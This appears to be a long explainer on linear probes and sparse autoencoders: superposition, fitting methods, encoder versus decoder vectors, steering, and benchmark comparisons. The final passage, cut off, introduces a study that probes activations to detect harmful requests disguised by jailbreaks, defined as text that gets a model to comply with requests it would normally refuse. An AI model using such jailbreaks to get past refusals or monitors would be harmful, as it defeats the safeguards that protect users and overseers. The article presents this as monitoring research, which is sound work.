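# Linear probes and sparse autoencoders: how two methods of reading features from neural networks relate

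## What are linear probes and sparse autoencoders?

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are methods from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use them to find out what information a network carries in its internal computations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict one chosen property of the input, such as whether a text mentions tennis, from the numbers inside the network. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with one hidden layer. Researchers train it without labels to rebuild those same numbers from a few entries in a long learned list, then inspect the entries to see whether they correspond to anything recognisable. Linear probes were first used on image classifiers in 2016, and researchers began applying sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023.

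### Activations and features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers, called the activation x, for each token. The length of this vector, d, ranges from several hundred in small models to several thousand in large ones. A feature is a property of the input with a numerical value, such as 1 if the text mentions tennis and 0 if it does not. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as a function of the text alone, so "mentions tennis" has a value for every text whether or not any network computes it.

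Both methods start from the same simple model of how features get into activations:

x = Az

Here z is the list of all m feature values for one input. The matrix A has d rows and m columns, and each column is the representation vector of one feature, the direction that the feature adds to the activation. If a text's only features are tennis and a cheerful tone, its activation is the tennis vector times the tennis value plus the cheerfulness vector times the cheerfulness value. Most entries of z are zero, since any one text covers a tiny fraction of what texts can be about. When at most k entries are nonzero, z is k-sparse.

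The equation is a hypothesis called linear representation. It requires only the step from z to x to be linear. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the features themselves are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the text. The hypothesis could still fail for some features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, note recent work in which interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Linear accessibility is the stronger claim that one vector per feature is enough to read the values back out of x, and linear representation does not guarantee it.

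### Superposition

A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than d features in that space, some of their representation vectors must overlap. Storing more features than dimensions in this way is called superposition.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colours. Suppose an activation has two dimensions and has to store three features, the amounts of red, green and blue. Red has the vector (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows 120 degrees apart. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) then have the same activation, (1/3, 0), because the salmon's green and blue together cancel two thirds of its red. But if no colour may contain more than two of the three ingredients, each activation corresponds to exactly one colour. This restriction excludes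 salmon and white.

Even when features are sparse, reading them can produce errors. An obvious way to read the amount of red is to take the dot product of the activation and the red vector. For pure green, this gives −1/2 instead of 0. This error is called interference, the contribution of other active features to the reading of one feature. Here, setting negative readings to zero fixes the error. ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, does this.

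Elhage and colleagues tested whether training would produce such arrangements. They built toy networks that compressed artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuilt them through a ReLU. With five features in two dimensions, and all features active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, superposition did not occur. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition, but not how much of it a large language model contains, and Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that a feature in superposition is useful only to the extent that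 its value can be read back despite the interference.

### How to build a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the probe as a measuring instrument in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, and the procedure has changed little since. They compared the probe to a thermometer that researchers can place at many points in a network without disturbing it.

To build a probe for "mentions tennis", a researcher collects texts that mention tennis and texts that don't, and labels them 1 and 0. She runs each text through the network, whose weights stay fixed, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. The choice of token matters because a language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) uses the last token of each text, so that the activation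 can reflect the whole text. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), which studies true and false statements, uses the punctuation mark at the end of each statement, because earlier experiments by Marks and Tegmark had found information there that affected whether the model labeled the statement true or false.

The next step is to fit the classifier. Logistic regression, the usual choice, estimates the probability that the label is 1 as

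p(x) = σ(b · x + c), with σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The vector b is the probe vector, and c is a constant that shifts the threshold. Training adjusts both to minimise cross-entropy, a loss that grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. Alain and Bengio's version, softmax(Wx + c), handles any number of classes. W has one row per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The fitting problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

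A second recipe needs no optimisation at all. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

b = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This is the difference-of-means probe, which Marks and Tegmark call mass-mean probing. Their refined version multiplies the difference by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. This tilts the probe away from directions in which the activations vary for reasons unrelated to the label, and it reproduces a classical method, Fisher's linear discriminant analysis. The refinement helps when the test data resemble the training data. Probes can also be fitted in other ways. For example, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses a linear support vector machine, which finds the plane with the widest margin between the classes. These methods can produce different vectors from the same data, and how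 well a vector classifies doesn't establish what it means.

The last step, testing on examples not used in the fitting, is essential because activations often have more dimensions than the training set has examples. In that case, a plane can almost always separate the two classes, even if the labels are random. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore penalised large probe vectors, chose the penalty's strength by validation, and scored each probe on a held-out set of at least 100 examples.

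In Alain and Bengio's experiments on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error on held-out images fell almost without interruption from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than the image itself does, so the error fell because the information had moved into a form that a linear classifier can use. But in a small network for handwritten digits, probes on the layers of the untrained network cut the error from 8% to 2%, so a concept can be readable from a layer even if the network never learned anything about it.

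### How to build a sparse autoencoder

A probe recovers one entry of z, specified by its labels. A sparse autoencoder has to estimate all of z and the matrix A from the activations alone. Mathematicians had studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning. Two papers applied sparse autoencoders to language models within weeks of each other, building on an interim report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues.

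In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on two small models of the Pythia family. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a language model with a single layer and 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 entries, and they studied one with 4,096 closely. They had also tried more powerful dictionary learning algorithms, but chose sparse autoencoders because they can handle very large datasets and because a stronger algorithm might extract features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access.

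The autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the activation into a long list of latent values h, and a decoder, which turns h back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

h = ReLU(E(x − s) + t)

x̂ = Dh + s

Each row of E is the encoder vector of one latent and works much like a probe vector. The corresponding column of D is that latent's decoder vector, and the columns together form the dictionary. The constants s and t are learned offsets. Ideally, D would match A and h would match z, apart from the order and scale of the entries.

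Training on a large stock of unlabelled activations minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sum of the latent values multiplied by λ, which the researcher sets. A higher λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction worse. Cunningham and colleagues explain that the dictionary vectors must keep a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

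*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK. The encoder keeps the k largest latent values and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly and the loss is just the reconstruction error. The OpenAI team used TopK to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Large autoencoders can have many "dead" latents, which stop activating permanently. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in the team's experiments. Countermeasures reduced the share to 7% in the largest autoencoder. Later variants include JumpReLU, which learns a threshold below which a latent is set to zero, and BatchTopK, which distributes a fixed total of active latents across a batch of inputs.

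A small example shows the machinery at work. Take the three colour vectors as the dictionary, use the same vectors in the encoder, and set the offsets to zero. Let the true feature values be 1 for red, 0.2 for green and 0 for blue. The activation is

x = 1 · (1, 0) + 0.2 · (−0.5, 0.866) = (0.9, 0.173).

The encoder takes the dot product of x with each of the three vectors and gets 0.9 for red, −0.3 for green and −0.6 for blue. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, which leaves h = (0.9, 0, 0). The decoder returns (0.9, 0), with a squared error of 0.03. Red is active but slightly too weak, and blue is correctly inactive. Green is also inactive, although it is present in x, because the interference from red outweighed its faint signal. TopK with k = 1 would give the same result.

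The error comes partly from the encoder and partly from the loss function. An algorithm that searched for an exact reconstruction from at most two colours would find the true values. But with λ = 0.2, the true values have a loss of 0.24, even though they reconstruct x perfectly, while the encoder's answer has a loss of 0.03 + 0.18 = 0.21. The lowest loss, 0.20, belongs to h = (0.8, 0, 0), which omits green and understates red even more. This is the shrinkage that Gao and colleagues cite as a drawback of the penalty. As λ approaches zero, the answer with the lowest loss approaches the true values, but only because this dictionary was correct from the start. A real autoencoder has to learn its dictionary under the same penalty.

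The TopK rule is also sensitive to its setting, k. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports a test on artificial data with 128 known features. TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of the features with k = 20 and 23.4% with k = 50. A bad setting is much harder to notice on a language model, because nobody has a list of the true features to check against.

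Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages in which it is most active and look for what they have in common. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as the most straightforward. Cunningham and colleagues automated the naming with a language model, which wrote a description of each latent and then used the description to predict how active the latent would be on other text. They scored each description by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, "Words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, a description about legal terms scored 0.19, and another description scored below zero.

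### What each method takes in and gives back

| | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What the researcher supplies | Activations with labels for one concept | A large stock of activations without labels |
| What training optimises | Prediction of the label | Reconstruction of the activation from few latents |
| What comes out | One probe vector and a threshold | A dictionary of thousands to millions of latents, each with an encoder vector and a decoder vector |
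| What a success shows | A linear classifier can read the concept from this layer, on data like the test data | A few dictionary entries at a time suffice to approximate the activations |

Neither success shows that the network uses the feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that a useful predictor need not correspond to any variable in the model's own computation, and that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations without recovering the features behind them. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which an autoencoder has unlimited latents and only one is active at a time. It could reconstruct everything perfectly by assigning a latent to every point in the space, but its dictionary would be worthless. There are also autoencoder results that parallel the untrained digit network. In several comparisons that Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, autoencoders on randomised language models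 had overall interpretability scores similar to those on trained ones.

### SAE probes and how to score them

To compare the two methods on the same task, researchers often combine them in an SAE probe, a classifier that takes latents as input instead of the raw activation. Kantamneni and colleagues passed labelled activations through the encoder of an existing sparse autoencoder. They computed each latent's average value on the positive and negative examples and kept the k latents with the largest difference between the two averages, where k was typically 16 or 128. They then fitted a logistic regression to those latents alone, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The labels determine which latents are kept and how the classifier weights them, but the autoencoder's dictionary is learned without them.

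For each of 61 classification tasks, Gao and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression to each latent and recorded the best result. Other designs pool over the text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), a study of GPT-4o, follows an earlier method that takes each latent's highest value across all tokens before classifying. Such a probe can detect a word in the middle of a passage even if that word has little effect on the activations at the last token, so a comparison is fair only if the ordinary probe also uses every token.

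Most of these comparisons report one of two scores. Both exist because plain accuracy misleads when a concept is rare. If 50 texts out of 1,000 mention tennis, a detector that always answers "no" is 95% accurate. Suppose a real detector flags 60 texts and 40 of them do mention tennis. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are correct, is 40/60, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of tennis texts that it finds, is 40/50, or 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

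F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That gives 0.73 here. F1 is low whenever precision or recall is low. This matters particularly for sparse autoencoders, because a latent may respond to a narrower property than its label suggests. For example, it may respond to tennis players but not to tennis courts, and so have excellent precision but poor recall.

F1 depends on the threshold between "yes" and "no", while the other score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC), does not. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. A detector that ranks the texts well but uses a badly chosen threshold can therefore have a high AUROC and a low F1.

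## Do the two methods find the same direction for a feature?

A linear probe has one vector for its concept, while each latent of a sparse autoencoder has two, an encoder vector and a decoder vector. A low cosine between the probe vector and the decoder vector is only weak evidence that the probe and the latent concern different features. (The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.) Even when both methods have found the same feature, the two vectors generally differ, because reading a feature from the network's activations requires a different vector from writing it into the autoencoder's reconstruction of them.

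### Reading and writing a feature

Suppose that activations have two dimensions and store two features, "mentions tennis" and "has a cheerful tone", each with the value 0 or 1. The representation vectors are

a₁ = (1, 0) for tennis and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for cheerfulness.

The vectors a₁ and a₂ both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.6. A cheerful text about tennis has the activation a₁ + a₂ = (1.6, 0.8).

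Using a₁ itself to read the tennis feature gives 1.6 for this text instead of 1, and 0.6 instead of 0 for a cheerful text about something else. The vector b₁ = (1, −0.75) gives the correct tennis value whatever the tone, because its dot product with a₁ is 1 and with a₂ is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The corresponding vector for cheerfulness is b₂ = (0, 1.25).

Under the general condition given by Garg and colleagues, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1, and bᵢ · aⱼ must be close to 0 for every other feature j, because bᵢ · aⱼ is the amount by which feature j interferes with the reading of feature i. The condition doesn't directly restrict the angle between two representation vectors. They illustrate this with a "cat" and a "happy" feature whose representation vectors are not at right angles. The cat probe is at right angles to the happy representation, and the happy probe is at right angles to the cat representation,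 so both readings are exact. With more features than dimensions, the zeros can only be approximate. In the three-colour example, no vector has product 1 with red and 0 with both green and blue.

Although b₁ reads tennis perfectly, its cosine with a₁ is only 0.8, an angle of 37 degrees. The angle can be much larger. Garg and colleagues start from a set of nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ, one per feature, plus two spare vectors a* and b* that are nearly orthogonal to all of them and to each other. They then set

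aᵢ = cᵢ + λa* and bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*.

The added parts barely affect any product bᵢ · aⱼ, so the readings stay accurate. But with λ = 3, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is about 0.1, while the representation vectors of any two different features have a cosine of about 0.9. This example proves that such vectors are possible, but real networks may be very different.

When bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, the cosine between the two vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths, so limiting their lengths also limits the angle between them. In the tennis example, the cosine is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors have length 1 and the reading errors shrink to zero, each feature's two vectors become identical and the vectors of different features become orthogonal. A longer probe vector also amplifies noise in the activation more. If the noise is equally large in every direction,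 its effect on the reading is 1.25 times as large with b₁ as with a₁.

### What each fitting method returns

A researcher who has only activations and labels will find a vector that depends on the fitting method. Linear regression of the tennis label on the activation returns b₁ exactly, because b₁ is the only vector whose dot product with the activation equals the label for every text. Logistic regression with a very weak penalty gives the same direction, which leaves the widest gap between texts with and without tennis.

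The difference of class means depends on which features occur together. If p⁺ is the share of tennis texts that are cheerful and p⁻ is the share among the other texts, then

μ⁺ − μ⁻ = a₁ + (p⁺ − p⁻) a₂.

When tone and topic are independent, the two shares are equal and the result is a₁, the representation vector. If 80% of tennis texts are cheerful but only 20% of the others are, it is a₁ + 0.6a₂ = (1.36, 0.48). Used as a probe, this vector gives 1.36 for a gloomy text about tennis and 1.2 for a cheerful text about something else, so a threshold of 1.28 would separate the classes perfectly. But the gap between these two scores, divided by the vector's length, is only 0.11, compared with 0.8 for b₁, so a little noise would cause errors.

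Marks and Tegmark's refinement fixes this by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance within each class. Within each class, the activations vary only along a₂, and multiplying by the inverse suppresses that direction. Given a little noise, so that the inverse exists, the result points almost exactly along b₁, whether or not the features are correlated.

A reading vector can also be converted into a writing vector. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe how to do this for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. Researchers in that field had been reading classifier weights as maps of where a signal comes from. In one of the paper's examples, the first sensor picks up the signal plus a heartbeat and the second picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so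 both sensors get weights of equal size, although the second contains no signal. In another example, the uninformative sensor gets twice the weight of the informative one. It cancels noise, so including it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights might cut the wrong tissue.

Their correction multiplies the probe vector by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations:

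a ∝ Σb.

Suppose half of the texts mention tennis and the features are correlated as above. Then Σ has the rows (0.52, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.16), and Σb₁ = (0.34, 0.12). This is 0.25 times the difference of class means, (1.36, 0.48). *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) derives the same relation for Fisher's discriminant, the covariance-adjusted probe, in any number of dimensions.

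The correction therefore has the same weakness as the difference of means. The direction it gives for tennis contains everything in the activation that varies with tennis, including part of the cheerfulness. Haufe and colleagues note that the result is only as good as the decomposition behind it. Their full formula handles several probes at once and divides out the covariance between the probes' readings. Given both b₁ and b₂, it returns a₁ and a₂ exactly, but the researcher has to know that cheerfulness matters and have labels for it.

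| Fitting method | Independent features | Correlated features (80% and 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on the tennis label | b₁ = (1, −0.75) | b₁ = (1, −0.75) |
| Difference of class means | a₁ = (1, 0) | a₁ + 0.6a₂ = (1.36, 0.48) |
| Difference of means, adjusted by the inverse covariance | direction of b₁ | direction of b₁ |
| Covariance times the regression vector | direction of a₁ | direction of a₁ + 0.6a₂ |
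| Full formula with probes for both features | a₁ and a₂ | a₁ and a₂ |

Probes trained on real language models can also point in a different direction from the difference of class means. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took activations from two models' step-by-step reasoning. They copied each activation into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and trained probes to predict whether it would produce the right answer. The probes could tell the two classes apart, but their weights did not point along the difference between the classes. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore used averages of the successful and unsuccessful activations, not the probe weights, to build vectors for changing the models' answers. If one researcher fits a vector by logistic regression and another subtracts class means, they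 could mistake the angle between their vectors for a disagreement about the feature, even if they used the same activations and labels.

### Which vector changes the model's output?

The difference matters for steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations to change what it writes. In the tennis example, adding a₁ raises the tennis value by 1 and leaves cheerfulness unchanged. Adding b₁, which equals 1.56a₁ − 0.94a₂, raises the tennis value by 1.56 and lowers cheerfulness by 0.94. For a neutral text, this makes cheerfulness negative, a value no real text has.

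Sadeghi and Becker tested how much this matters in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, for truthfulness and for positive sentiment. They constructed a series of directions,

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where Σ_W is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A small λ applies the full covariance adjustment and gives a reading vector, while a large λ gives the plain difference of means. They used each direction both as a probe and for steering. To keep the steering comparison fair, they compared all directions at a strength that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

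The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means, but steering worked best closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, so the exact position of the best steering direction is uncertain. There is much stronger evidence that it lies closer to the difference of means, as it did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

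### Encoder vectors and decoder vectors

A sparse autoencoder needs to do both tasks, and it uses a separate set of weights for each. In the tennis example, an ideal autoencoder with two latents has b₁ and b₂ as its encoder vectors and a₁ and a₂ as its decoder vectors. Its latent values equal the true feature values, and its reconstruction is exact. With tied weights, where the encoder reuses the decoder vectors, a cheerful text without tennis would get the latent values 0.6 and 1, and the reconstruction would be (1.2, 0.8) instead of (0.6, 0.8).

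Trained autoencoders show the same division. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a mean cosine of 0.57 between the encoder and decoder vectors of the same latent. The cosine was lower for latents that closely resembled others, as the example predicts. The best reading vector for tennis, b₁, tilts away from a₁ only because a₁ and a₂ overlap. If they were at right angles, the best reading vector would be a₁ itself. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls the mismatch natural and benign, since the encoder vector determines when a latent is active and the decoder vector determines what it adds. Garg and colleagues likewise address confusion over which set of weights contains the "true" feature vectors by pointing out that a feature has one vector of each kind.

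A probe vector therefore corresponds most naturally to an encoder vector, and a difference of means to a decoder vector, but neither match has to be exact. An encoder can also suppress interference with its offset and ReLU. If the encoder vector is a₁ and the offset subtracts 0.6 before the ReLU, the latent is 0 for a cheerful text without tennis, 0.4 for a gloomy tennis text and 1 for a cheerful tennis text. This latent detects tennis without error, although its encoder vector is 37 degrees from b₁, but it gets the value of the feature wrong. The decoder has an advantage over the difference of means when features are correlated. Because the autoencoder fits all its latents together, it can separate tennis from cheerfulness without labels for either, provided that it learns a separate latent for each.

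### Why a cosine can mislead

In the tennis example, the correct tennis probe, b₁, has a cosine of 0.80 with the tennis decoder vector. The difference of means from the correlated texts has a cosine of 0.83 with the cheerfulness decoder vector. A researcher who counted any cosine above a fixed threshold as a match could therefore match the difference-of-means tennis probe to the cheerfulness latent, but fail to match the correct probe to the tennis latent.

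The cosine between a reading vector and a writing vector also depends on the coordinates. Suppose we describe the same activations in coordinates where a₁ and a₂ are perpendicular and have length 1. Then b₁ and a₁ are identical, so their cosine rises from 0.8 to 1, though the network and its features have not changed. The dot product b₁ · a₁ is 1 in both coordinate systems because, if M is the matrix that converts old activations into new ones, a writing vector is multiplied by M and a reading vector by the transpose of M's inverse. Sadeghi and Becker used versions of these two rules to carry vectors from one language model to another, with a fitted linear map in place of M. They found that each kind of vector transferred well only under its own rule.

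The ranking of cosines across a dictionary is still informative. Decoder vectors usually have the same length, so the one with the highest cosine also has the largest dot product with the probe vector. For an accurate probe vector, this product should be close to 1/‖a‖ for the matching decoder vector and close to 0 for the others. For example, b₁ has a cosine of 0.8 with the tennis decoder and 0 with the cheerfulness decoder. Even in the construction by Garg and colleagues, where the matching cosine is only 0.1, the other cosines are near 0.

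*Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) compared two types of concept vector, derived from labelled images, with the features of a sparse autoencoder in an image model. Both types picked out features related to the target concept that were absent from a random selection, but the cosines between the concept vectors and the features were all fairly small. The paper suggested that the ordinary dot product may be the wrong measure of similarity. The low cosines are harder to interpret because the autoencoder had tied weights, so it used the same vectors for both reading and writing features.

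### Comparing activity and effects

Better evidence comes from what the probe and the latent do on the same inputs. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define three measures for comparing latents j and k from two autoencoders trained on the same layer. Decoder similarity is the cosine between their decoder vectors. Activation similarity compares their values h over many inputs:

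E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] E[hₖ²]),

where E is the average over inputs. It is 1 if the values are always proportional and 0 if the latents are never active together. Causal similarity compares the changes in the model's output when a researcher removes one latent's contribution or the other's.

The first two measures can disagree completely. Suvorikova and colleagues construct two latents with the same decoder vector, one active only when a quantity is at most 2 and the other only when it is above 2. Their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. In a second construction, two latents always have equal values but perpendicular decoder vectors, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1. Training discourages the second arrangement because, as *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* explains, an autoencoder could merge the two latents into one and reconstruct equally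 well with a lower sparsity penalty.

Training can favour a milder version of the first arrangement. Suppose the tennis autoencoder has a third latent, with a decoder vector of length 1 along a₁ + a₂. This latent can reconstruct a cheerful tennis text alone with a value of 1.79, whereas the text previously needed two latents with a value of 1 each. The total penalty therefore falls from 2 to 1.79. The tennis latent keeps its decoder vector but is now active only for tennis texts that are not cheerful, which are a fifth of all tennis texts in the correlated data. Its decoder similarity with the original tennis latent is 1, but its activation similarity is 0.45. A tennis probe would disagree with the narrowed latent on most tennis texts, and comparing decoder vectors would not reveal the disagreement.

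In practice, when decoder similarity between latents in two autoencoders is high, it predicts how similarly the latents activate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2. Above a decoder cosine of 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. But this result compares two writing vectors, so it doesn't justify the same inference from a cosine between a probe vector and a decoder vector.

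The definitions by Suvorikova and colleagues cover only pairs of latents, but activation similarity extends easily to probes. A researcher can compare the probe's scores with the latent's values on the same held-out texts. In the tennis example, b₁ and the ideal tennis latent would give identical numbers on every text, despite the cosine of 0.8.

However, activation similarity depends on the choice of texts. In the correlated data, the tennis and cheerfulness features have an activation similarity of 0.8. When the features are independent, it falls to 0.5 rather than 0, because each feature is active half the time and they often coincide by chance. Gloomy tennis texts and cheerful texts on other topics are the most useful, since only these distinguish a tennis latent from a cheerfulness latent.

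Comparing effects takes an extra step, because a probe only reads the activation and adds nothing to it. The researcher first has to choose a writing vector for the probe's concept, such as the difference between the mean activations on texts with and without the concept, with other features balanced across the two groups. She can then remove that vector's contribution from a set of activations, separately remove the latent's contribution from the same activations, and compare how the model's outputs change.

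This test can reveal differences that comparing decoder vectors misses. Suvorikova and colleagues show that when the later layers respond linearly to the activation, causal similarity is the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between the two vectors' effects on the output. It therefore can't exceed the activation similarity, but it can be far below the decoder similarity, because the part that the two vectors share may not affect the output. For example, decoder vectors proportional to u + 0.1v and u − 0.1v, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors, have a cosine of 0.98. If the later layers don't respond to u, the two vectors push the output in opposite directions.

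## Which method detects a labelled concept better?

In most published comparisons, a classifier trained directly on activations detects a labelled concept at least as well as an SAE probe. SAE probes have done better in some tests, mainly those where they could use every token of a text and the ordinary probe used only the last one.

Researchers had good reason to expect SAE probes to do better. An activation in Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, has about 3,500 entries, so a linear probe fitted to 50 examples can easily pick up chance patterns in the sample. An SAE probe with 16 latents has only 16 weights and a threshold. If one of those latents tracks the concept, the SAE probe should need fewer labels and be less affected by wrong labels and new kinds of text. Statisticians call such a built-in preference for some solutions over others an inductive bias.

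### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this expectation on 113 yes-or-no tasks, which ranged from simple ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models.

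The baselines for the SAE probes were logistic regression, logistic regression on the principal components of the activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, with ten settings tried for each. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from three autoencoders with dictionaries of roughly 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents.

With this many candidates, picking the method with the highest test score would favour methods that scored well by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used a rule they call the "quiver of arrows". For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded only that method's AUROC on the test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two results measures how much SAE probes would help someone who has to choose a method before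 seeing the test data.

Adding an SAE probe to the methods a researcher can choose from can lower her test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on both validation and test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. If she picks the method with the best validation score, she will use the SAE probe and get 0.88 on test instead of the 0.90 she would have gotten with logistic regression.

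Something like this happened under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. The rule chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This was not very surprising, because an inductive bias matters little when labels are plentiful, which also made the harder conditions a better test.

| Condition | What varied | Comparison | Average result |
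|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Baselines with and without SAE probes, chosen on validation data | No gain from SAE probes |
| Imbalanced classes | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Same | No gain from SAE probes |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50%, with clean test labels | Logistic regression against one SAE probe with 128 latents | SAE probe no better |
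| Shifted data | 8 tasks, with test texts that differed from the training texts | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | SAE probe often worse |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because their validation data were misleading. For one condition, the data contained the same wrong labels as the training data, and for the other, they lacked the shift. The shifted texts included translations, texts with cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and deliberately difficult versions of two standard language tests.

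The selection rule doesn't explain the lack of a gain. It chose SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in the difficult conditions. With very few examples, it favoured them because many methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. They acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once gives the rule more chances to pick one that scored well by luck. But when they compared SAE probes with logistic regression directly, logistic regression had the higher average in every condition. Results were similar on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in all the conditions they repeated, which excluded shifted data, although SAE probes did well on a few individual datasets.

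These findings reversed the conclusion of a blog post that the same researchers had published a few months earlier, which recommended SAE probes as a useful addition to a practitioner's tools. In the post's tests on about 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the best baseline in 27% of all combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the training labels flipped, they beat logistic regression on more than 40% of the datasets.

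Part of the change comes from what the researchers measured. A win rate ignores the size of the wins and losses, and in the post, SAE probes both won and lost by the widest margins when data were scarce. A method can win 35% of the time and still lower the average, particularly if nobody can tell in advance when it will win. The evidence on wrong labels also changed, since the advantage of SAE probes grew with the share of flipped labels in the post, but in the paper they did worse as that share rose.

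The choice of layer may have put the sparse autoencoders at a disadvantage. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, but a concept might have its own latent at some other layer and none at layer 20. A linear probe can make up for this by combining thousands of weakly related directions, while a probe restricted to 16 latents is much less able to. Choosing the layer separately for each method and task would be fairer. The Llama experiments have the same problem, since they also used the layer where the baselines did best. A different choice favoured the autoencoders. The researchers selected them, and the numbers of latents, partly by their test scores under standard conditions, which they describe as a slight leak of test data.

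### Harmful requests and unfamiliar jailbreaks

Eight shifted tasks are a small sample. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one such shift in more depth. They trained probes to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful, and complicated the task with jailbreaks, which are pieces of text designed to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They labelled a harmful request as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

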